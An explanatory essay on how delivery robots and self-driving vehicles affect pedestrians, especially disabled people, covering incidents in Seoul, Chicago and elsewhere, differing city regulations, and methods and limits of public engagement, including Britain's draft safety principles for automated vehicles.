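Delivery robots had been operating in two districts of Seoul for more than a year when Cheon and Shin (2026) studied how people got on with them. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, they spent a week in each district, walking beside the robots from docking station to customer and interviewing people they met on the way. One district was in the busy centre, with about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day. The other was a newer area of offices and flats on the outskirts.

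In both districts, people consistently made way for the robots, which rarely moved aside for anyone. When a person was in its path, a robot sounded a car horn or played a recording of a woman politely asking to pass. It stayed silent when the obstacle was a banner, a box, a dog or another robot.

Reactions changed within a single day. Office workers on their way to lunch complained that the robots were in the way, while some of those coming back patted them. A survey on the same street could get different results before and after lunch. People also fiddled with the robots' antennas and opened the food compartments of parked ones. Cheon and Shin take this as a sign that there is no norm yet about touching robots. Their paper mainly introduces a research method and doesn't report how often any of this happened.

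### The work of making room

Brown and colleagues filmed passengers making similar adjustments around floor-cleaning robots at the European airport they studied. In one clip, a robot stopped in front of a couple and a mother with her child. After a few seconds they all began to walk round it, but the robot started moving too, and the mother had to pull her child along almost at a run to get past.

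At an airport café, a robot headed for the gap between the first and second people in a queue of three. They moved apart to let it through. It stopped, wiggled and eventually went round the queue, so the third person had to move too. Outside a toilet, a robot drove towards the gap between two travellers and their luggage. They grabbed their bags, and the robot ended up blocking the toilet door.

Each of these episodes delayed people by a few seconds. Brown and colleagues argue that public places cope well with small disruptions, which makes such delays easy to overlook. Suppose a robot delays 200 people a day by three seconds each. The total is only ten minutes a day, and hardly anyone would complain. The robot may be worth having if it saves the cleaners an hour, but that saved time doesn't go to the passengers it delays.

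The airport considered the robots a success, and they did save time, but they also made extra work for the cleaners, who now had to look after them. When passengers got off a plane through a gate that had been empty moments earlier, a robot got stuck in the crowd and a supervisor had to drive it away by hand. Staff swept under the benches, where the robots couldn't reach, and sometimes cleaned again where a robot had already been.

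Some of this work happens far from the street. *Breaking Ground*, by Mlynář, Nanchen and Ehrenzeller, follows tests of a self-driving parcel van in Bern, Switzerland, in 2024. During two test drives, a founder of the company rode in the van and stayed on the phone to developers in another city for more than 40 minutes. One of the developers was practising driving the van by remote control. The founder said the van can seem 15 to 20 km/h faster to a remote driver than it really is. A remote driver may therefore go more slowly than necessary, and people on the pavement would probably blame the software.

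### Crashes and a traffic jam in Chicago

Two companies, Coco and Serve, operate about 100 delivery robots in Chicago, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter. Serve's chief executive said three sensors had failed at once. Two days later, a Coco robot hit another shelter. Coco said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had tried to get round a post by steering the robot through the shelter.

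Better sensors might have prevented both crashes, but the second was also a failure to recognise what a bus shelter is for. People stand in shelters, so a considerate driver would stay out of one even if the way through looked clear. Coco has since told its operators never to drive through shelters, and Serve's robots now slow down near them.

On Monday 31 August, a runner filmed several Coco robots jammed together on a pavement. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reported that residents were frustrated about robots blocking space pedestrians need. In a statement quoted in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco blamed a "deployment error" that made the robots all change route at once as they left their station for the day. Coco said the robots were moving normally within minutes and that it had since fixed the fault.

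Human couriers are unlikely to cause a jam this way, because they don't all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 100 couriers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a wrong turn each morning. If their mistakes are independent, five or more will take a wrong turn on the same morning about once in 14 million mornings. If 100 robots share software with a fault that appears on one morning in 1,000, all of them will take a wrong turn on the same morning about once every three years. Testing one robot at a time might never reveal the problem, since a single robot on an unexpected route doesn't block anything.

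### Wheelchair users and blind pedestrians

In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street when she found a Starship delivery robot on the dropped kerb she needed. She had to climb the kerb beside it, which was painful and could have left her stuck halfway. FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* reports that the university paused its trial of the robots, which apparently waited on dropped kerbs before crossing. Waiting there is convenient for a robot but can block a wheelchair user's only way off the road.

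Haben Girma, who is deafblind, met another Starship robot in Mountain View, California, the following year. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, she describes how it stopped about 30 cm from her guide dog's nose and stayed there. She could walk round it, so the same behaviour that had endangered Ackerman only annoyed her. When she tried the company's delivery app, it didn't work with her phone's screen reader, so she couldn't order anything from the robots she had to deal with on the pavement.

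A robot can also get in someone's way while moving to avoid them. On 12 September 2025, a Serve robot in West Hollywood repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter. It then stopped suddenly and he hit it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The full stop was the robot's fail-safe response to a person nearby.

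Chaney and the robot may have kept moving to the same side, as two people meeting in a corridor sometimes do, though Serve didn't describe the robot's predictions in detail. Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views within two weeks. Some viewers accused him of staging the collision, and he received death threats. Serve's own account supports his complaint that the robot had blocked him.

These cases can't show how often robots obstruct disabled people, and a company's overall accident rate may leave out someone who has to turn back at a blocked ramp. To measure the problem, a city could ask wheelchair users and blind people to travel regular routes and record every obstruction, including bins and parked scooters, so that it could compare robots with existing obstacles.

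Robots might also make pavements easier to use. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coco will send data on pavement hazards from its robots to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. The app would be more useful if it also warned people where the robots were.

### Attacks and stand-offs

In late March 2026, someone kicked over an Uber Eats delivery robot in central Philadelphia around midnight. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the robots weren't supposed to be out after 10 pm, and that a pedestrian had sat on another one earlier that month. People have also vandalised delivery robots in Sheffield, England, according to MyJoyOnline.

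These attacks and the calmer scenes in Seoul don't show that Koreans respect robots more, because the robots were operating in different conditions. The Seoul robots worked from 9 am to 4 pm on weekdays, and in the central district an employee watched them from a distance. The Philadelphia robot was out at midnight on a Saturday. A fairer comparison would put robots on similar streets at the same hours, with the same supervision.

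Self-driving cars have also met hostility. 360info describes attacks on vehicles in early trials, threats against their operators, and people who stepped in front of a car to see what it would do. Their motive matters for the prediction that pedestrians will walk out in front of vehicles they know will stop. As the vehicles become familiar, this should become rarer if people do it out of curiosity and more common if they do it to save time. Researchers could tell which is happening by counting how often people step out on the same streets over several months.

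A self-driving car can seem too timid and too pushy in the same encounter. Brown and colleagues describe social media videos in which a self-driving car appears to wait for another car, then starts moving just as the other driver does. If a company responded to complaints about timidity by making its cars set off sooner, it could make this problem worse. It may help more if the car signals clearly whether it will wait or go, and then does so.

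### Permits, pilots and bans

Cities have responded to pavement robots very differently, even within North America.

| Place | Rules for delivery robots |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | Testing only, with at most nine robots in the whole city |
| Toronto | Banned from pavements and cycle tracks since December 2021 |
| Chicago | Pilot scheme until May 2027, with bans in two small areas |
| Washington, DC | Permit holders may use pavements and crossings |

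The San Francisco Public Works Code limits each company to three robots, and a permit lasts 180 days, with up to two 90-day extensions. Smart Cities Dive reports that the robots must keep to areas with few pedestrians and stay below about 5 km/h, with a human operator within about 9 metres. With so few robots, a jam like Chicago's is very unlikely. But the city also can't learn from these trials what a large fleet would do, so they will be of little help in deciding whether to allow one.

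Toronto banned these robots mainly on accessibility grounds. Ontario had proposed a ten-year pilot, and in November 2021 the Toronto Accessibility Advisory Committee's *Automated Micro-Utility Devices* (2021) recommended keeping the robots off pavements and cycle tracks. A City of Toronto document calls the proposed pilot a hazard for people with low mobility or low vision, and for children and older residents. The council approved the ban that December, with a fine of $150, though The Robot Report notes that it could reconsider once the provincial pilot starts.

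A ban protects people who can't easily get out of the way, but it gives up any benefits, such as fewer car trips. Since Toronto banned the robots before they were common, it will have to learn from other cities how large the harms and benefits are.

Chicago approved its robot pilot in 2022. In December 2025 the city added a dedicated way for residents to report problems with the robots through its 311 service line, and by June 2026 a petition to suspend them had about 4,400 signatures. Complaints and signatures are a poor measure of how most residents feel, because people who are content rarely report it. The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the council acts.

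The rules also differ on who has to give way. The D.C. Code's *Operation of a personal delivery device* gives robots in Washington the same rights of way and duties as pedestrians, except that they must yield to traffic. If "traffic" means only vehicles, a robot has as much right to the pavement as a pedestrian. Ontario's proposed pilot would have required robots to yield to pedestrians, according to Smart Cities Connect.

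Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed small remotely operated robots on pavements since April 2023, at up to 6 km/h, and requires them to give way to pedestrians. South Korea's transport ministry first allowed delivery robots in Seoul and other cities through a two-year exemption from traffic rules, and they have operated there since July 2023. MyJoyOnline describes both countries as liberal, but Japan's speed limit is lower than the 10 km/h proposed in Ontario.

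A duty to give way may not change much in practice. A robot that stops in front of someone and asks to pass has arguably given way, but the person still steps aside. A more useful rule might require robots to leave a certain width of pavement clear and to move off a dropped kerb when someone approaches.

Starship has operated delivery robots in Britain since 2018, but in July 2026 the government was still only planning to legalise them on pavements. Geekweek Interia's *Z drogi śledzie, robot jedzie. Na chodnikach może się zrobić tłoczno* describes a sharp dispute over whether they are safe.

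### Tokyo and London as tests

Waymo's planned services in Tokyo and London will test whether people outside the United States accept how its taxis drive. *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the two companies will launch Japan's first driverless taxis in 2027. The taxis will be Toyota bZ4X electric cars running Waymo's system. Toyota plans to market the car in Britain too, where people also drive on the left.

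If the same car runs in both countries, researchers can compare reactions without adjusting for differences in size or appearance. They could record how long pedestrians hesitate in front of the car, how often other drivers honk at it, and how often it and a pedestrian both stop and wait, then compare the results with those for human-driven taxis.

Wayve, a British company working with Uber, is racing Waymo to launch robotaxis in London, according to Digital Journal's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* (2026). If experience of British roads matters, Wayve's cars should cause fewer misunderstandings at first. But the two systems also differ in their technology, so fewer misunderstandings would be only weak evidence that local experience helps. The evidence would be stronger if the gap appeared mainly where British and American customs differ, such as at zebra crossings, and shrank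 as Waymo's cars gained experience.

Commercial success would not show that bystanders approve of driverless cars, because it depends on passengers, who choose to ride and may like a car that pushes through a crowd. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports that the council passed a rule requiring a human monitor in driverless vehicles, but the mayor vetoed it and the council failed to override the veto. Whether such vehicles operate in a city can depend on one official as well as on residents' opinions.

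### Do fleets of machines change local customs?

The best evidence so far that machines can create a new custom comes from Seoul. After more than a year, people there routinely stepped aside for robots, although robots were a tiny share of the pavement traffic. This differs from the experiment in which a minority changed a whole group's convention, because pedestrians in Seoul were adapting to the robots rather than copying them.

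Making way for robots may be a habit, though, rather than a social norm. Josh Robertson, who started the Chicago petition, told CBS News that when a robot came towards his family with its headlights on, they "instinctively got out of its way", as people do for a vehicle. He resented having to do this in a space meant for pedestrians. If many people feel the same, stepping aside for robots could become common without people thinking it right.

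Self-driving cars could also change what pedestrians expect, even if human drivers behave as before. At London side roads, about 31% of drivers give way. If self-driving cars always gave way, half of all turning cars would stop even if only about 28% of them were self-driving. Pedestrians might then start to expect turning cars to stop, which would be dangerous if they couldn't tell which cars had human drivers. If they could tell, they might learn to expect different behaviour from each kind of car.

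Human drivers might also start to copy the machines or take advantage of them by cutting in. In the Swedish project *AI in motion* (2021–2025), Brown and Broth set out to study how people change their behaviour around self-driving vehicles and whether pedestrians and cyclists bear the burden. The observations from Seoul and the airport can't show this, because they include no measurements from before the machines arrived and cover how people treat robots, not each other.

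Chicago could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers could film similar pavements in areas that ban robots and in neighbouring areas that allow them, and count how often people make way for prams, wheelchairs and each other. If the pilot ends in May 2027, they could repeat the count a few months later. Suppose people who had lived with robots still moved aside more readily than people in the areas without them, and had not done so before the robots came. The robots would then have changed how people treat each other. Chicago's robots are already on the streets, so researchers would need older film to see how people behaved before. Cities that have not yet allowed robots could start filming now.

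## How can the public shape the way these machines behave?

Operators don't need pedestrians' permission to send a delivery robot down the pavement, so bystanders can influence how it behaves only if someone asks them or they speak up. Public engagement means organised ways for people outside the companies developing a technology to question, inform or decide how it is used. It ranges from a five-minute survey to a committee that can refuse a permit.

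### Three reasons to ask people

People have a right to some control over the machines on their streets because they bear some of the risk and inconvenience. This holds even if they would choose exactly what the experts would have chosen. A council that consults residents only after signing a contract with a robot company has wronged them, however good the robots are.

People also know things that designers don't. The designers whose robots waited on dropped kerbs in Pittsburgh presumably meant no harm, and any wheelchair user could have warned them. *Rethinking engagement in urban design* (Belkouri, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) draws on five self-driving vehicle pilots in northern Europe and argues that participation should start before anyone has settled on a technical solution. The groups involved have different problems to solve. Manufacturers need revenue, for example, while pedestrians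 need to be safe.

Governments and companies also consult people to win acceptance. This is not wrong in itself, because if self-driving vehicles do save lives, public hostility to them could lead to avoidable deaths.

The three reasons can lead to different responses to the same finding. Suppose a survey finds that many residents are frightened when a robot follows them. A company that wants acceptance may publish a leaflet explaining that the robot is safe, while one that wants to learn may make the robot keep further back. If residents have a right to a say, somebody should also ask them whether they want the robot there at all.

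### What is wrong with aiming for acceptance?

Jack Stilgoe, a researcher at University College London, has argued for years that acceptance crowds out the other two reasons. In *Rejecting acceptance*, Stilgoe and Cohen (2021) describe a common model of engagement in which people become aware of self-driving vehicles, then accept and finally adopt them. They particularly criticize the model for treating people as users rather than citizens. It has no place for someone who understands the technology but doesn't want it.

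A senior official told a European Commission expert group on the ethics of autonomous vehicles not to focus on whether automation was desirable or feasible, because the main objective was to increase public trust and acceptance. Stilgoe and Mladenović (2022), who report this in *The politics of autonomous vehicles*, would rather ask who wins, who loses, who decides and who pays.

Surveys of passengers can overlook bystanders. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, only 3.7% of respondents were willing to use a self-driving vehicle slightly less safe than a competent and careful human driver. The share rose to 36.8% for an equally safe vehicle and 56.5% for a slightly safer one. These figures don't measure how safe a vehicle must be before pedestrians accept it on their street.

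The same survey shows that studying acceptance can help the public. DG Cities, a consultancy, concluded that vehicles would need to exceed the British safety benchmark to win support, which is a reason to make them safer. Such research does harm when organisers treat every objection as a misunderstanding to correct.

### What can each method deliver?

| Method | Who takes part | What comes out | Typical bias |
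|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and online games | Hundreds to millions of people, for a few minutes | Percentages, rankings and short comments | Answers depend on the options offered and on who responds |
| Deliberative dialogues | Dozens to hundreds of people, usually for hours or days | Reasons, conditions and recommendations | Organisers' materials steer the discussion, and busy people stay away |
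| Street-level workshops | Small groups who know a place | Detailed observations and new questions | Interested locals and the researchers' own concerns dominate |
| Co-design with disabled people | A few people with relevant experience, ideally over months | Requirements and tested prototypes | A few people's needs stand in for everyone's |
| Complaint channels | Anyone affected who knows how to report it | Problems with a time and place | People who give up or stay away leave no record |

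The Moral Machine, with its millions of forced choices about crashes, is an extreme case of the first method. Open questions avoid suggesting answers. In *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US*, 4,860 British and 1,890 American respondents wrote what came to mind about self-driving vehicles and why anyone should or shouldn't develop them. They mentioned safety often, more as a worry than as a hope. But they wrote only 27 words each on average, which is too few to explain how a vehicle should behave at a side road.

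Co-design goes further than asking disabled people for their opinions. They help write the requirements, try out prototypes and judge whether a fix works. The choice of participants matters because people with different disabilities can have conflicting needs. A kerb that is flush with the road suits a wheelchair user, but a blind person may rely on the edge to tell where the pavement ends. A company that worked only with wheelchair users could make its robots worse for blind people and still say that it had consulted disabled people.

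Complaints cost little to collect and can reveal problems nobody thought to ask about, but the number of complaints doesn't reliably show where problems are most common. Suppose robots obstruct people 1,000 times a month in one district, where 1% of those affected complain, and 200 times in another, where 10% do. The city receives 10 complaints from the first district and 20 from the second, so it might send its inspectors to the second even though the first has five times as many obstructions. People in the first district may complain less often because more of them don't speak the language of the form or have learned that complaining achieves nothing.

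### National and international dialogues

In a deliberative dialogue, people learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their views. Stilgoe's *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions* describes a British exercise as the world's first large-scale, in-depth public dialogue on connected and autonomous vehicles. Sciencewise, the government's public dialogue agency, initiated the exercise.

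Participants in the UK government's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* attended an introductory evening, then spent a full day experiencing the technology and defining the "boundaries of acceptability", according to the report's appendices. They returned for half a day to discuss barriers and solutions. Defining boundaries gives people a chance to reject some uses. The government expresses less doubt in the main report's foreword, where it describes Britain as "on the verge of a transport revolution" that will change travel within a generation.

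Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs citizens' debates, took a similar idea abroad. Its *International Citizens’ Dialogue on Driverless Mobility* describes a first round in 2018 in five French and two American cities, followed by a larger one in 2019. Each debate lasted a day. The organisation's *Citizens’ debate on driverless vehicles* explains that participants worked through about fifty questions in six sessions, on subjects such as disabled people's mobility, job losses and personal data. The organisers kept experts out so that nobody would feel judged, but this left nobody with technical knowledge to correct mistakes.

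The published participation totals differ. Missions Publiques' *What do people want?* (2019) reports more than 1,000 participants in 24 local dialogues across eight countries, while SUTD's *What do Singaporeans want from Driverless Mobility?* reports more than 2,500 participants in 24 cities. *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility* (Chng, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed results, analysing the answers of 945 people in 15 cities in North America, Europe and Asia.

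People in all 15 cities were optimistic about driverless mobility and trusted national governments most to lead its introduction. They preferred driverless mobility as public transport. Trust fell as the level of automation rose. Chng and colleagues think this may be partly because of how people learn about automation. If automation is presented level by level, each level looks harder than the last and so more dangerous. Starting with a driverless shuttle and explaining how it works might have produced different answers.

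Singapore was the only Asian city in the series. Its dialogue took place on 27 April 2019 at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), which organised it with the research institute TUMCREATE. Residents discussed the same questions as people in Europe and North America, but at least one organiser was interested mainly in public acceptance. TUMCREATE's *Citizens’ Dialogue on Driverless Mobility* introduces the event by calling such acceptance critical to a nationwide network of driverless vehicles. One city also can't show what people elsewhere in Asia think, especially as Singapore is far richer than most of its neighbours.

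Dialogues like these reveal more about what people want the technology for than about how they want it to behave. A transport ministry can use a preference for public transport, but that preference doesn't help an engineer decide how long a driverless bus should wait for someone hesitating at the kerb.

### AI in the street

Street-level workshops get closer to the details of a place because people discuss it while standing there. In 2024, five teams of researchers, designers and artists in the British-led project "AI in the street" each picked a site and looked for AI there with local people. *Reciprocity Deficits* (Taylor, Marres and colleagues, 2025) calls these exercises "everyday AI observatories".

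| Site | Who took part | What they did | What came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holyhead Road, Coventry, a test road for self-driving vehicles | Residents and an arts company | Group walk, then drawing maps and diagrams | Boxes on lampposts that seemed to have nothing to do with people |
| Cambridge city centre | Local government staff | Walks about accessibility | A notice about AI cameras too high to read from a wheelchair |
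| South and East London | Residents and artists | Mapping workshops at three sites | Ideas for lights and signals that respond to people with poor sight |
| Leith Walk, Edinburgh | Residents, public services, creative organisations and passers-by | Data walks, maps and a street installation | A camera pointing at an electronic billboard |
| Logan, Australia, a drone delivery area | Residents and small businesses | Collecting stories and making a documentary | A service that dropped local shops |

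On a data walk, people look for devices that collect data in a street and discuss what they might be for. In Edinburgh, participants shared photographs in a WhatsApp group as they walked. The team then used the participants' comments to write prompts, which appeared on a screen inside a large black box on the pavement. Passers-by wrote their replies on cards. One person was happy for the city to count cyclists or work out how many buses to run, as long as the data was anonymous and private companies didn't use it for advertising.

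Taylor and colleagues conclude that AI in these streets has a "reciprocity deficit". The idea comes from Jane Jacobs, who argued in 1961 that city streets stay safe and pleasant because the people in them keep an eye on each other. You can see somebody who watches you from a shop doorway, and greet them or ask them for help, but when a camera on a lamppost records you, you can't tell who is watching or get an answer from it. A Coventry resident made the same point about Google Street View: "They observe but are unobservable themselves."

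Explaining the camera better would not be enough to repair this. Holyhead Road already had signs about number-plate cameras and a notice about the planning application for the test equipment. One participant objected that such messages go in only one direction, like orders. For a pavement robot, reciprocity might mean moving when someone asks it to and carrying a phone number that a person answers.

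Interests conflicted most clearly in Logan. Residents had enjoyed having coffee and food delivered by drones from the company Wing. After the trial, Wing partnered with large chains, and small local shops disappeared from the service. One resident, who would have preferred spending on parks and public transport, complained that nobody had asked the people of Logan whether they wanted drones.

Even so, many participants wanted to use the technology. The University of Warwick's *AI innovation missing the mark for local communities* reports a suggestion from Logan that drones could bring meals to elderly people. Coventry residents thought live traffic monitoring could help make streets quieter and less polluted. The report recommends setting up observatories for such monitoring across Britain.

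The project's groups were small, and each team used its own methods, which may explain differences between the sites. People often couldn't tell whether a device used AI, and their examples included loyalty cards and ordinary card readers. Much of what they said therefore concerns data collection by companies and councils rather than how a moving machine behaves toward the person in front of it. The Cambridge walks were about accessibility, but the participants were officials. Officials can notice that a sign is too high, but finding out which obstacles matter most to wheelchair users requires asking them.

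Groups like these can discover a problem but can't show how many people share it. The university's announcement says that "communities across the UK" feel AI is built around them, not for them, but four British sites are too few to establish that. A survey could test the claim, with questions based on the walks.

### Who shaped Britain's safety principles?

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to write a statement of safety principles, which it will use to decide whether a self-driving vehicle may go on the road. The government asked for evidence in the summer of 2025 and received 80 responses, 15 of them from individuals. The organisations included nine from insurance, seven developers or manufacturers and 11 safety and road user groups. According to the summary of responses, *Automated vehicles*, none was a disability group, although the principles will govern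 how vehicles behave around disabled people. Some disabled people may have replied as individuals or through a road user group.

The government also commissioned six workshops with 84 members of the wider public in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes their discussion of the Act's benchmark, that a vehicle should be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver.

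Separating drivers and non-drivers was a good decision, because a mixed group might have settled on a compromise that hid their disagreements. In all three places, most drivers thought most British drivers were careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed, and they described feeling unsafe near their homes. In Norfolk, some drivers worried that vehicles which followed every rule would frustrate the people behind them, while non-drivers wanted vehicles to keep to the Highway Code very closely. Rural non-drivers were the hardest to recruit, partly because they had to travel to Norwich.

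Before the workshops, 37.9% of participants thought the benchmark was reasonable, and afterwards 72.6% did. Most of the increase came from people who had been unsure. But the facilitators had shown participants a chart that placed careful and competent drivers well above average, and the researchers say that people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it to mean this higher standard. The workshops therefore measured support for the benchmark after an explanation that most of the public will never hear.

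Participants also had less freedom than the discussion suggested. Some wanted to replace "careful" with "safe", but Parliament had already put "careful and competent" into the Act. The government could still choose a higher standard or decide what the phrase should mean in practice.

The draft principles appeared in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles*, which explains how the government dealt with many of the suggestions.

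| What some people asked for | What the draft does |
|---|---|
| Define good driving by behaviour rather than statistics | Bases its principles largely on behaviour |
| Consideration for other road users | Includes being considerate around people most at risk |
| Fairness between groups of road users | Says vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group |
| A standard above careful and competent | Keeps the standard at careful and competent |
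| A numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions | Sets no target |

The public influenced the form of the principles more than how demanding they are. The government argued that a higher standard would be hard to define, would depart from emerging international rules and could delay vehicles that might save lives. It rejected a numerical target because British pilots will be too small to test one. Suppose human drivers in an area seriously injure someone once every 10 million miles. A pilot of 50 cars that each drive 40,000 miles a year would cover 2 million miles a year. Cars that were only as safe as human drivers would still have about an 82% chance of finishing the year without seriously injuring anyone.

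That is a good reason not to require proof that a vehicle meets a safety target before it goes on sale, but the government could still set a target for later, when there are enough vehicles to measure. It must already report on their safety every year.

It is also hard to trace a particular phrase to the people who asked for it. Drivers in Leicester suggested "considerate" as a third C, and the word is in the draft. But organisations that answered the call for evidence also wanted vehicles to take care around vulnerable people, so the word might well have been included without the workshops.

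The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The industry body ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government expects the full set of rules by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). The final statement will show whether the consultation changed the draft.

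National principles also leave open who decides for a particular city. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) examines who may permit driverless passenger services there and what criteria the services should meet, including accessibility and road danger. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026), a long-standing sceptic about the technology, welcomes the report's call for more local democratic accountability and complains that central government controls the timetable rather than Transport for London.

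### From an objection to a specification

Engineers can't program a vehicle to be "considerate" until someone says what that means in a particular situation. Suppose residents at a workshop object to delivery robots waiting on dropped kerbs. The table shows how a city could turn the objection into something it can enforce. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding | Robots waiting on dropped kerbs block wheelchair users, who may be left in the road |
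| Requirement | Wait at least 1.5 m to one side, and drive onto the dropped kerb only when the whole crossing is clear. If forced to stop there, move off before anyone approaching has to slow down |
| Test | 300 approaches by people using wheelchairs, canes and prams, from the pavement and the road, in daylight, darkness and rain |
| Monitored measure | Stops of more than three seconds on a dropped kerb, per 1,000 crossings |

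The finding has to include why residents object. If they had said only that robots get in the way, an engineer might have programmed the robots to wait until someone on the pavement asked to pass. That would not help someone stepping off the road onto the pavement as the lights change.

The requirement determines how far the robot must see. If it needs one second to react and three seconds to drive clear, a wheelchair user moving at 2 m/s will travel 8 m in those four seconds. The robot must therefore recognise that person from at least 8 m away. If it can do so only from 5 m, it has to react and clear the kerb within 2.5 seconds or use other crossings.

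If the robot passes all 300 approaches, the city can be about 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 1% of similar ones. Thirty approaches without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. The testers should include people who didn't help write the requirement, since they may approach in ways the writers hadn't thought of.

Monitoring should count every long stop, even when the robot detected no one, because a robot that fails to detect a wheelchair user will also fail to record that it blocked one. City staff could check a sample of crossings in person, since the company has an interest in reporting few long stops. If 100 robots each cross 40 roads a day, a limit of one long stop per 1,000 crossings would still allow four long stops a day. Residents should have a say in whether that number is acceptable.

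The city would then need to go back to the people who objected. A robot that waits 1.5 m to one side may now block a shop door or stand on the raised paving that blind people follow. Residents who see only that the number of long stops is falling would not know about these new obstructions.

### Has engagement changed any machine's behaviour?

Public pressure has more clearly changed where machines may go than how they behave. The University of Pittsburgh paused its robot trial after Emily Ackerman described being blocked by a robot, and Toronto banned pavement robots after its accessibility committee advised against them. In both cases, disabled people or their representatives had a specific objection, and an institution had the power to act on it.

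The dialogues and workshops described above produced opinions, recommendations and, in Britain, a draft policy, but they have not yet changed when a vehicle brakes or where a robot waits. Nissan's researchers did tell their engineers about the habit of piggybacking at junctions, which they had learned about by watching and interviewing people, but those people had no part in deciding how to use the finding.

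Crashes have had a clearer effect, since both Coco and Serve changed their practices around bus shelters after the collisions in Chicago. Companies rarely explain why they change their software, so complaints and workshops may have had effects that outsiders can't see. A company could remove the doubt by publishing what people asked for, what it changed and which software version included the change.

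### Extractive or decorative?

Some critics doubt that participation can give the public much power. Taylor and colleagues cite work by Mona Sloane and others, who point out that people already participate in AI systems by supplying the data they depend on. A pedestrian who steps round a robot may be helping to train it without having agreed to or being paid. A workshop can have a similar problem if residents spend an evening explaining their street and only the company benefits, by improving its product.

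The charge fits Logan fairly well. Residents and local shops helped make the trial a success, but the shops then lost their place in the service, which no agreement had guaranteed them.

Participation is only for show when nothing people say could change the decision. The planning notice for Holyhead Road informed residents about the equipment but didn't make them feel they had any influence over it. The British workshops were not just for show, because the draft describes safety in terms of behaviour, as participants did. But when participants discussed whether "careful and competent" should be the benchmark, Parliament had already largely settled the question.

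Neither charge is a good reason to stop asking people. Without engagement, companies would still collect data from the street, and they would know even less about whom their machines obstruct. Organisers can answer the critics by saying in advance which decisions are still open and explaining afterwards why they rejected each major request. They can't honestly promise to satisfy everyone, since groups such as the drivers and non-drivers in Norfolk want different things.

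Paying members of the public and giving them power over decisions matters more than consulting them again. A robot company that needs wheelchair users to test its machines could pay them what it pays other specialist testers, and agree beforehand to keep the robot off the street if it fails their test.
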